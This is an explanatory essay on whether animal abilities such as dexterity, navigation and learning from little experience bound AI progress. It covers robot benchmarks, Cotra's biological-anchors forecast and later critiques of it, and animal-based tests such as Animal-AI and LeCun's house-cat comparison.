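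All nine models earned full marks for steering the robot through a warehouse. None of them got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in the rack. They got a box onto a shelf only by squeezing it between the robot's palms, without closing the robot's fingers. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts. In a separate experiment, the models were told that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine broke it at least once.

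AI models built specifically for robots also have trouble with unfamiliar tasks. The table below draws on two benchmarks, *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) and *RoboLab* (2026). It also uses two developers' accounts of their own robots, the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) and numbers from the company Figure in Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. The last row is from *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey of the field by Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026).

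| Source | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* | Handling objects in ways that take common sense | Under 30% on every task |
| *RoboLab* | Complex tasks in simulation, best-known model | 13.5% |
| *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* | 30 tasks on four types of robot | 45%, reported by the developer |
| Market Business News | Tidying, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes | 56%, reported by the developer |
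| Rivière and Denain | Picking and moving goods in warehouses | Over 99%, according to roboticists |

The tests differ too much for anyone to rank the robots by these numbers. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes how GPT-6 Astra briefly came first on another benchmark, RoboDojo. The model did very well on tasks that needed some general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, and badly on tasks that needed precision. If the benchmark had included a few more precision tasks, another model might have come first.

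Still, a company can design a warehouse around its robots and keep it that way, whereas people's homes are all different and keep changing. Rivière and Denain consider robots' inability to cope with new objects and places the main obstacle. They think speed matters less, because although robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as a person, a robot can fold laundry while its owner is out.

Some of the failures involve things that many animals can do. A jay, for example, can find nuts that it buried months ago. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, robots' success rate fell below 20% when something covered an object or blocked the robot's view of it, and to zero in tasks that involved one object inside another. But robot models with quite different designs failed in much the same way, and the researchers suspect this is because developers had fine-tuned them all on the same data, in which such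 situations are rare. Training data also made a large difference to Figure's robots, which completed 56% of their trials after training on a large dataset of human behaviour, but only 9% without it. If the problem is mostly a lack of data, robots could improve quickly once somebody collects more.

Robots have improved fastest at moving around. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, according to Hindustan Times' *What the robots are telling us* (2026), or 8.86, according to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026). Both times beat Usain Bolt's record of 9.58 seconds. A year earlier, the fastest robot had needed over 20 seconds. Other robots fell over, one lost a leg mid-sprint, and one ran into a wall.

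Animals no longer clearly outperform robots on rough ground. Companies use four-legged robots for inspections there, and a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree has walked for several hours in snow at −47 °C. Unexpected conditions are still a problem. One company's robot could walk on almost every surface but had trouble with an unusually grippy carpet, so the engineers bought many carpets.

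Animals are still far ahead of robots in energy use and in learning from little experience. Long-endurance drones and the best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a battery. A drone flying at 70 km an hour would have to recharge a dozen times to cover 1,800 km, a distance from which homing pigeons have returned. Engineers often record hundreds of demonstrations to teach a robot a task that lasts 10 to 30 seconds. The company Physical Intelligence says it collected under nine hours of data for most of a set of household challenges, such as turning a key in a lock. Its robots succeeded about half the time.

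### Does useful work need human hands?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that the companies building humanoid robots are training them on the wrong data. His companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and thousands of factory robots. His current company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors' money.

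Companies such as Tesla and Figure hope a neural network will learn to control robot hands from enough video of people using theirs. They point out that networks learned speech, images and language from large amounts of data. Brooks replies that engineers prepared the data carefully in all three cases, splitting sound into frequency bands, keeping neighbouring pixels together, and breaking text into common pieces of words. They could do this because people had already spent a long time learning to record and transmit sound, pictures and writing, whereas nobody has yet found a way to record touch and play it back.

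Brooks thinks this is a serious problem because human hands depend so much on touch. The hairless skin of one hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. In an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she dropped and fumbled matches and took about four times as long. Brooks predicted that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Scientific American notes that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had said six months earlier that useful humanoids were only a few years away.

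The match experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because the woman had suddenly lost a sense she had relied on all her life. A machine that never had it might learn to manage in other ways. When a reader made a similar point about a woman born without touch who works as a law clerk, Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from other people's. Someone without touch can't reach into a bag and find the right object by feel. Brooks seems right, but his answer doesn't tell us how many jobs require this kind of dexterity.

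Brooks also admits that language models surprised him. Most researchers had expected that a machine would need experience of the physical world to use words well, but text was enough. Video could similarly be enough for robots to learn to use their hands, though it doesn't record the forces a robot must get right to handle a dish without breaking it.

Brooks is mainly arguing against the claim that humanoids will soon do any manual job a person can do. He expects plenty of robots in fifteen years, but thinks many will have wheels instead of legs, and suction cups or two-fingered grippers instead of hands. Online shops already send many goods in soft packages that suction cups can easily grip. Similarly, planes can't land on a branch, so people built runways. If Brooks is right, investors in humanoids will probably lose a lot of money, but robots could still take over much of the world's physical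 work.

### When part of the work stays slow

Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 60 go on tasks that AI learns to do instantly and 40 on tasks that it can't speed up. The project now takes 40 days, so it runs 2.5 times faster. Making the AI cleverer won't help any further, because the 60 days have already gone. In general, if AI does a share p of the work s times faster,

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

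| Share of the work AI speeds up | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

The strongest reason to think animal abilities matter is that the slow 40% may consist of physical work, such as running experiments or building factories. If it does, the lack of skilled robots limits how much AI can achieve, however good it is at mathematics.

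In a well-known estimate of this kind, the economist Daron Acemoglu concluded in 2024 that AI would add only about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Erdil roughly reconstructs the reasoning. Language models could affect about 20% of tasks, measured by wages, and 23% of those would be profitable to automate, which is 4.6% of all tasks. Automation would save 30% of the labour cost of these tasks, and labour is about half of their total cost, so they would become 15% cheaper. This is equivalent to a productivity gain of about 17.6% on 4.6% of tasks, or 0.8% overall, which is close to Acemoglu's figure.

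Erdil accepts this as a reasonable estimate for slightly better language models, but objects that it holds the list of tasks fixed for ten years, when AI will probably learn to do things it can't do today. If the list grew until AI did 60% of all work for almost nothing, the same sort of arithmetic would make the economy 2.5 times as productive. Spread over ten years, that would be growth of 9.6% a year, far faster than the world economy has grown in any decade.

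So a bottleneck can limit AI's effects without preventing it from being transformative. AI that cheaply did the work that earns 60% of the world's wages would pass Karnofsky's test, which requires over half, even if people had to do the rest forever. The bottleneck is a better argument against forecasts that the economy will soon double every few months.

The calculation also assumes that the slow part stays the same size. If a better choice of experiments let the team in the example skip half of its slow work, the project would take 20 days and run five times faster. But at first, people would still have to do the remaining experiments. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that physical production will grow first through AI directing human workers, and later through factories that robots run by themselves. It predicts that this growth will start later than the rapid improvement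 of AI software and be slower at first, but says the amount of physical labour could eventually double within days.

If people can do the manual work for AI, research may not require robots with hands. Dexterity would then be left out of one sufficient set, as in the invented example above. But the supply of human manual labor would still limit growth until robots could add to it.

Even perfectly skilled robots would take years to make much difference. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. The world's entire output of precision gears could supply about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million if gear makers expanded aggressively.

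If 10 million such robots each worked a third as fast as a person but for 20 hours a day, each would do nearly seven hours of human work daily, about as much as one full-time worker. Denain and Rivière say that billions of people do physical work, so the robots would add less than 1% to the total. Robots could later speed up production by helping to build more robots. The supply of gears and factories limits production here, and that has nothing to do with how hard it is to copy an animal.

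### Can a mind do without the animal parts?

Some animal abilities might matter for thinking itself. Moravec called reasoning a thin veneer that works only because much older knowledge about sensing and moving supports it. AI as Normal Technology goes further, suggesting that there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could learn without the rest. If so, any set of abilities sufficient to transform the world would include some of what animals know about the physical world, and robots' failure to keep track of hidden objects would be a warning about AI in general.

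The results from 2026 mostly count against the strong version of this claim. Language models can write the program that moves a robot even though they can't get a sock into a washing machine. GPT-6 Astra did best on the RoboDojo tasks that needed knowledge and worst on those that needed precise movement. A machine can evidently do quite a lot of reasoning without most of the sensorimotor knowledge that Moravec thought supported it. It may have learned enough about the physical world from text and pictures, or it may need less than he supposed. A weaker version of the claim could still be true, since these models might be worse at engineering or laboratory science than they would be with experience of handling objects.

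Learning from little experience is the animal ability that AI is most likely to need to transform the world. Kokotajlo gives it as an example of a possible obstacle. Understanding AI points out that nobody has worked out how to make robots learn on the job as flexibly as people do. Scientists need this ability as much as plumbers do, because research consists largely of problems that nobody has met before.

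When a robot learns something, its maker can copy the result to every other robot of the same kind, which animals can't do. A skill that needs a million hours of practice would take one robot 114 years to learn, but 10,000 robots sharing the practice could learn it in 100 hours. Copying helps with tasks that many robots do in many places, such as folding towels. It helps much less with things that come up only once, such as the odd behaviour of an old machine in one factory or an experiment that nobody has tried.

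## Is a bird, a mouse or a human the right benchmark for forecasts?

Heninger measures AI against a bird. Other people have used a bee, a mouse, a cat, a small child or an adult human, and they disagree widely about how far AI has come. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote Open Philanthropy's 2020 forecast of transformative AI, described the problem in an interview (Filan 2021, *Forecasting Transformative AI*). AI might learn to do everything a bee does, then everything a fish does, then a bird, then a primate. Or it might progress from baby to toddler to schoolchild, or automate 0.1% of jobs one year, 1% the next and 10% the year after. People had told her that AI was a couple of years or a thousand years from its goal, depending on the measure they had in mind.

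A good benchmark animal has to meet three conditions, and no species does well on all of them. Its abilities should be relevant to the forecast, so that a machine that matched them would change the world or be close to doing so. Researchers should be able to measure its brain in a unit that also applies to machines. And there should be a test that is fair to both the animal and the machine.

### Why "bird level" isn't a step below "mouse level"

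The number of neurons is the easiest thing to measure about a brain. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues (2016) counted them in 28 species of bird by dissolving the brain tissue into a soup of cell nuclei and counting a sample under a microscope. The table compares some of their results with figures for other animals. Its last column covers the cortex in mammals and the corresponding region in birds, the pallium. These regions handle much of an animal's learning and planning.

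| Animal | Neurons in the brain | Neurons in the cortex or pallium |
|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | about 1 million | no direct equivalent |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 14 million |
| Pigeon | 310 million | 72 million |
| Raven | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |

Birds have more neurons than mice, so people who imagine AI progressing from insects to birds to mice to humans have birds and mice in the wrong order. A pigeon has more than four times as many neurons as a mouse, and a raven has about 30 times as many. Even the goldcrest, a songbird that weighs far less than a mouse, has about twice as many. Songbird and parrot brains hold, on average, twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same weight. "Bird level" is also a vague target, since a macaw has ten times as many neurons as a pigeon.

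An animal with more neurons isn't necessarily more intelligent. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. A bee has only a million neurons, yet it can learn to recognise particular human faces.

A pigeon is a poor benchmark for most forecasts because its most impressive ability is navigation, which few jobs require and machines can do with satellites. A raven would be better because it solves new problems, but researchers know much less about its brain than about a mouse's. The mouse has the best-studied brain of any mammal, and researchers have tested mice in mazes for decades, but AI that could do everything a mouse does might not be able to do any paid job. Bees have small brains and are easy to test, but AI that matched them might not be able to do any paid job either.

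Humans are the only species whose abilities would clearly be enough to transform the world. But the human brain is hard to use as a benchmark, because estimates of how much computation it performs differ by a factor of 10,000. Tests designed for people can also overstate a machine's ability, because the machine may have memorised the answers.

### How Cotra turned a brain into a date

Cotra used a human as her benchmark. In her forecast, AI is transformative if it makes the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. She thought a virtual worker that could do any remote job about as well and as cheaply as a person would have that effect if people ran enough copies. She treated this as sufficient but not quite necessary, because a somewhat less capable model with some superhuman skills might have the same effect. She then estimated how much computation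 it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020, and when somebody could afford it.

Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated the brain's computation. A human brain has about 10^15 synapses, each of which passes on a signal roughly once a second, and each signal is equivalent to perhaps 1 to 10 arithmetic operations. This gives about 10^15 operations per second, with a range of 10^13 to 10^17. Cotra raised the estimate to 10^16 to allow for engineers doing worse than evolution.

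Running a model is much cheaper than training it. Astral Codex Ten explains how she got from one to the other. A model that performs 10^16 operations per second would have about 10^15 adjustable connection strengths. From the way training costs had grown with size in earlier systems, she estimated that

training computation ≈ 10^30 × H

where H is the "horizon", the number of seconds the model has to act before it can find out how well it did. A model that guesses the next word finds out almost at once. One that plays StarCraft, a strategy game, has to wait about ten minutes to learn whether it has won. Somebody who starts a company may need ten years. Cotra didn't know which horizon transformative AI would need, so she used three ranges, each centred about three powers of ten above the last.

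Her other estimates came more directly from biology. If a machine could learn as efficiently as a child, it would need only about 10^24 operations, as many as a brain performs while a person grows up. Erdil used the same figure.

But a child starts with a brain shaped by evolution, so developers might also have to repeat evolution's search. Cotra estimated the computation in that search by multiplying the time since the first neurons (about 10^16 seconds) by the number of animals alive at any moment (about 10^21) and the computation each one performs (about 10^4 operations per second), which gives about 10^41 operations. The last two figures are for nematode worms, which are so numerous that their brains together do about as much computing as all the human brains alive today.

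Her final anchor treats the 750 million bytes of the human genome as the adjustable parts of a model. Evolution searched through genomes, which are much smaller than brains, and engineers might be able to do the same.

Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* gives the central estimate for each anchor and how much weight she put on it:

| Anchor | Training computation (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
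| One human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized model, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% |
| Human genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized model, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized model, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% |
| All of evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the largest estimate is too small. Astral Codex Ten swaps the weights for the short and long horizons, and its figures for computation are mostly lower because they leave out some of Cotra's adjustments. For instance, Cotra starts the lifetime figure at 10^24 and raises it, partly because human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones.

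In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 operations, so a training run of 10^33 operations would have cost ten quadrillion dollars, far more than all the money in the world. Cotra expected three trends to make training affordable. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. The price of computing would halve every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it hit 1% of the largest economy's output. Together, these trends implied a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100.

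Cotra's calculation, like Erdil's, depends on how much a brain computes. It doesn't involve copying a brain, so the electron spins in a bird's eye hardly affect it.

### The missing planet

A critic pointed out that the evolution anchor's estimate of 10^41 operations covers only the animals' brains. The animals responded to food, predators, weather and each other, so anybody who reran evolution would also have to simulate a world for them to live in, which might take many times more computation than the brains. Evolution was supposed to be the safest anchor because repeating everything it did ought to be enough to produce intelligence, but that includes the animals' world as well as their brains.

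Another reader estimated how detailed a simulated world could be without adding much to the computation needed for the brains. In Cotra's estimate, the brains alive at any moment perform 10^25 operations per second, so another 4 × 10^24 for the world would raise the total by only 40%. Spread over the earth's surface of about 5 × 10^14 square metres, that would give each 10-metre by 10-metre patch nearly 10^12 operations per second, about as much as a good graphics card provides. That sounds like enough for decent physics. But if every worm needed its own detailed surroundings, each would get only about 4,000 operations per second.

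Cotra had considered the computation needed to simulate an environment and judged it small. A model that learns from text needs no simulated world, and running a video game takes about as much computation as running the AI that plays it. This defence is stronger for the other anchors than for the evolution anchor, because training a model on text doesn't rerun evolution. The critic seems right that 10^41 is not a true upper bound, but this hardly affects the median forecast because Cotra gave the evolution anchor only a tenth of the weight.

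### What happened when somebody checked the bees

Cotra used the honeybee to check her method. If computation is a fair way to compare brains with machines, a model that uses as much computation as a bee's brain should be about as capable as a bee. She thought image-recognition models passed this test. She also said that DeepMind's StarCraft program used about as much computation as a honeybee and seemed about as impressive. In response, Astral Codex Ten asked which ability she was comparing.

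In *How does bee learning compare with machine learning*, posted under the name guicost, Open Philanthropy intern Eleni Shor looked for a task that both bees and machine learning models had attempted, and chose classifying pictures from very few examples. In a 2004 experiment, bees flew into a maze and saw a picture of a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem or a landscape. Further in, they chose among four pictures, and the matching one led to sugar water. The experimenters had trained the bees only to find an identical picture, but when they switched to different pictures of the same kinds of thing, the bees still chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

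This is better than it sounds, because each picture probably looked about 20 pixels wide from where the bees chose. The nearest comparison Shor could find was a neural network that classified small images into five categories with 73% accuracy. She estimated that the bees would have managed about 55% with five choices.

She then compared how much computation the bee and the network used. She applied Carlsmith's figures for human neurons to the bee's million neurons and billion synapses, counting only the third of the brain that handles vision and learning. This gave 4 × 10^9 operations per second. If a bee takes five seconds to decide, it uses 2 × 10^10 operations, while the network used about 2 × 10^7, which made the network a thousand times more efficient.

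If the same ratio held for people, transformative AI would need a thousandth of the computation of the human brain. Putting that into Cotra's model moved the median forecast from about 2050 to 2035. Shor only partly trusted this result and moved her own estimate to 2045. Her caution was sensible, because the network could only classify pictures, while the bee also had to fly, find its way out and remember where the sugar was. Rohin Shah, who edited a newsletter on AI alignment, guessed that a fair comparison would reduce the network's advantage from a factor of a thousand to about 20.

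The bees also needed far fewer examples to learn a new kind of task. A benchmark that counts only computation will make machines look better than they are, because they tend to use more experience than animals do.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks forecasts of this kind can't work whichever animal they start from. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky 2021) begins with Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated from studies of the retina that the human brain performs 10^13 operations per second. Moravec expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010, and strong AI to arrive with them. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but strong AI did not arrive with them.

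Yudkowsky says the arrival date of general AI depends on three things. The first is how much computing power people have, which follows a fairly steady trend. The second is how much they know about designing minds, which is much harder to measure. The third is how much computing power it takes to build AI at a given level of knowledge, and he thinks we know almost nothing about that. The trend in computing power is therefore not enough to predict a date.

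Yudkowsky also denies that we can learn much about how much computation a machine would need from how much a brain uses. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has time for no more than 100 steps in the blink of an eye, though billions of neurons work in parallel at each step. A computer chip can perform a billion steps one after another in a second. Some problems take far more operations to solve in a few highly parallel steps than in many smaller steps done one after another, so he is confident that a good enough designer could match a human mind with fewer operations than a brain uses. The brain also uses about 20 watts, and nobody thinks that using 20 watts makes a computer intelligent.

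His argument shows that a brain's computation is neither a minimum nor a target, but not that the number is useless. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard of the method and still finds it useful for putting bounds on when AI might arrive. For example, if nobody could afford the computation in even the lowest anchor for fifty years, AI within ten years would be surprising.

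### What the forecast got wrong

Six years later there was enough evidence to check the method, and Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, did so in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He thinks its unusual parts held up well and that the mistake was in something much more ordinary.

Cotra was about right on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. She was badly wrong about algorithms, which she assumed would make training about 30% more efficient each year. The true figure was closer to 200%. Overall, her model projected that the effective computation behind the best AI would grow 3.6 times a year, but it grew 10.7 times.

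GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train. If transformative AI needs 10^12 times as much effective computation, growth of 3.6 times a year would get there in 22 years, in 2042, and growth of 10.7 times a year would take 12 years, until 2032. John Crox put the corrected growth rates into a later version of the model by Tom Davidson and got 2030.

Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her estimate of algorithmic progress came mostly from one study of image recognition, which measured how much less computation it took each year to match a 2012 system. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and by 2020 matching that system was easy.

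One of Alexander's readers suspected that social pressure had determined Cotra's answer in advance, and that if she had got algorithms right, she would have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date. Alexander doubted it, because there was hardly any other research on the subject for her to use. The reader's theory is difficult to test, since a forecast close to the conventional view would look the same with or without social pressure.

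As Alexander reports in *Open Thread 422*, Cotra had estimated how much worse AI was than a brain partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Another reader, David Schneider-Joseph, pointed out that most of these comparisons had nothing to do with the AI of 2020. Somebody using them in 2000 or 2040 would get nearly the same answer, even though AI algorithms in those years would be completely different. Comparing aeroplanes with birds, or dialysis machines with kidneys, can show how engineers usually do against evolution, but not how advanced a particular technology is.

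Yudkowsky's forecast also holds up fairly well in the review. He had said that AI would probably arrive before 2050, either because existing methods succeeded sooner than Cotra thought or because someone invented a better one. Existing methods have improved much faster than she expected, and Alexander doesn't think any change since 2020 has been big enough to count as a new paradigm.

The choice of anchor mattered surprisingly little. The highest and lowest anchors mostly cancel out, and Alexander finds that keeping only the human brain, with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result. The same is true, to some extent, of the choice of species. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's. If a model's size and its training data both grow in proportion to the number of neurons, a human-sized model takes about 1.5 million times as much compute to train as a mouse-sized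 one. At growth of 10.7 times a year, that puts the human-sized model six years after the mouse-sized one. It would come just under five years after a pigeon-sized model and about three years after a macaw-sized one.

These figures are based on the assumption that a mouse differs from a person only in scale, which is surely false. But they suggest that someone who believes this kind of forecast shouldn't be very reassured to hear that AI is only at the level of a mouse.

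### Giving machines the tests that animals take

Some researchers have tried to compare machines with animals directly, rather than by counting operations. Animal psychologists have hundreds of experiments that need no language. For example, they hide food behind a screen to see whether an animal remembers it, or put food behind a transparent barrier to see whether the animal will walk away from the food to get around the barrier. The Animal-AI environment, which Matthew Crosby and colleagues introduced in 2019, reproduces many of these experiments in a simulated arena. The AI sees the arena from ground level and moves around looking for food, and its developers don't see the test problems in advance.

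In 2022 Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues gave some of the tests to 52 children aged 6 to 10 and to 30 AI systems, including the top two from a 2019 competition. The children and the AI systems did about equally well when they only had to find their way to food. The children did much better when they had to make a detour, work out by elimination where the food was, or remember an object that had gone out of sight. Both did badly at using tools. Researchers later found that language models could solve some of the problems in the arena, but fewer than the children.

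This comparison between machines and people is fairer than most, because both steered through the same arena with the same view. However, no crow or mouse has taken the test in this form. The results show that the 2019 AI systems lacked some abilities that many animals have, but they don't show which animal the systems resembled. Those systems were also tiny by current standards.

Anthony Zador and colleagues (2023) propose a more ambitious test, the embodied Turing test. In Alan Turing's original test, a machine had to pass for a person in written conversation. In the embodied version, an artificial animal has to interact with the world as skilfully as its living counterpart. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees. Zador and colleagues argue that animals share a basic ability to deal with the physical world, which evolved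 over hundreds of millions of years, and that human intelligence depends on it.

A machine could pass this test by any method, so it tests simulation, not emulation. It also handles the differences between species well, since each artificial animal has to do what its own species is good at. It is a much weaker benchmark for transformative AI, because an AI could run half the economy without being able to build a dam out of sticks, and the language models of 2026 already reason about many things without a squirrel's agility. A forecaster therefore wouldn't learn very much from a failure, although a pass would be impressive.

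### Is AI dumber than a cat?

Yann LeCun, one of Zador's co-authors, made the best-known animal comparison in AI. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wrote in 2024 that before worrying about how to control AI much smarter than people, we need at least the hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. He argues that a cat understands how physical objects behave, remembers what has happened to it, and can plan a complicated series of movements. He thinks language models do none of these things properly because they learn mainly from text. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds "world models", systems that learn to predict how the physical world will change.

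Good evidence supports part of this. A cat will wait beside the gap where a mouse disappeared, whereas robots in the *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* benchmark succeeded less than 20% of the time when something covered an object or blocked their view of it. No robot can yet jump onto an unfamiliar, cluttered shelf as well as a cat can.

But LeCun's claim combines several abilities, and AI has some of them without the others. AI models now plan and carry out programming work that would take a person hours. This is planning by any ordinary standard, and no cat can do it. If LeCun meant a different kind of planning, his claim is that AI lacks a cat's physical skills, which is true but much less surprising. The cat also fails the first condition for a benchmark, because nobody has shown that AI needs a cat's understanding of the world to do scientific research or most office work. AI could therefore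 transform the economy while still being worse than a cat at some things.

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience on LessWrong, came to almost the opposite conclusion in 2022. He argued that the ability of both brains and artificial networks depends mainly on their training computation, and that AI systems have been roughly as capable as animals whose brains used a similar amount. On this view, people who dismissed the networks of the 2010s as no better than insects were right, but should have expected the networks to improve as fast as their training computation grew. He gave a 75% chance of human-level AI by 2032.

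It is hard to decide what counts as roughly as capable. Cotra's figure of 10^15 operations per second for a human works out at about 12,000 per neuron. At that rate, a pigeon's brain performs 3.6 × 10^12 operations per second, or about 10^20 in its first year. Training GPT-3 took about a thousand times as many. GPT-3 could write a passable essay but couldn't do anything a pigeon does. Cannell answers that he is comparing general capability and, in the end, economic value, not behaviour. He pointed out that neural networks already recognised images about as well as the human visual system does, and matched the brain's language areas in most respects.

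A commenter who liked the argument wanted to test its central assumption by training a network to match a cat's visual cortex at recognising images, allowing for how flexibly a real cat uses its eyes. The commenter was 80% confident that AI would not outperform an animal at about the level of a cat or a raven, and 60% confident that even an AI that beat the animal in one area couldn't do so in more than three areas as broad as vision.

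This would be a better test than LeCun's remark, because it could come out either way. Much depends on what "flexibly" means. If the network only has to label photographs, machines can probably pass already. If it has to judge whether a branch will bear its weight, or notice a bird from the movement of a few leaves, someone would first have to build the test, and perhaps a body for the network. Another reader suggested measuring how well an AI plays a video game after only 20 hours of practice. EfficientZero had already passed a version of that test, though only on simple Atari games.

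### Do species form a ladder?

All these comparisons are easier if species can be ranked so that each can do everything the ones below it can do, and more. We could then find the highest-ranked species that AI has matched and count how many remain between it and humans.

Animals can't be ranked on a single scale of ability, because each species is good at what its ancestors needed to survive, and these abilities only partly overlap. A person can do far more than a pigeon but can't fly home or detect the earth's magnetic field, and a bee sees ultraviolet light. Macaws and monkeys have similar numbers of forebrain neurons, but their lineages split more than 300 million years ago, so neither is an earlier stage of the other.

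AI fits on the ladder even less well. In line with Moravec's paradox, it learned to write and do mathematics before it could reliably pick things up or keep track of hidden objects. The models of 2026 are above mouse level in some abilities and well below it in others, so whether they have reached that level has no single answer.

A forecaster could therefore consider abilities one at a time instead of choosing a species as the benchmark. For Cotra's virtual worker, the relevant abilities are those used in remote jobs, such as writing, programming, managing a project and learning an unfamiliar task with little practice. Only the last has an obvious counterpart in animals. The bee experiment is a decent measure of it, and one of the few in which the animal has a clear advantage. A pigeon's homing and a cat's leap are relevant instead to forecasts about delivery drones or household robots.

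On this approach, humans are special only because they are the one proven example of a set of abilities that is enough to build an industrial economy. AI that matched all those abilities would certainly be transformative, but AI that lacked many of them might be too. Cannell goes further and suggests that a direct model of even a honeybee's brain may come after human-level AI, because there is little economic reason to build one.
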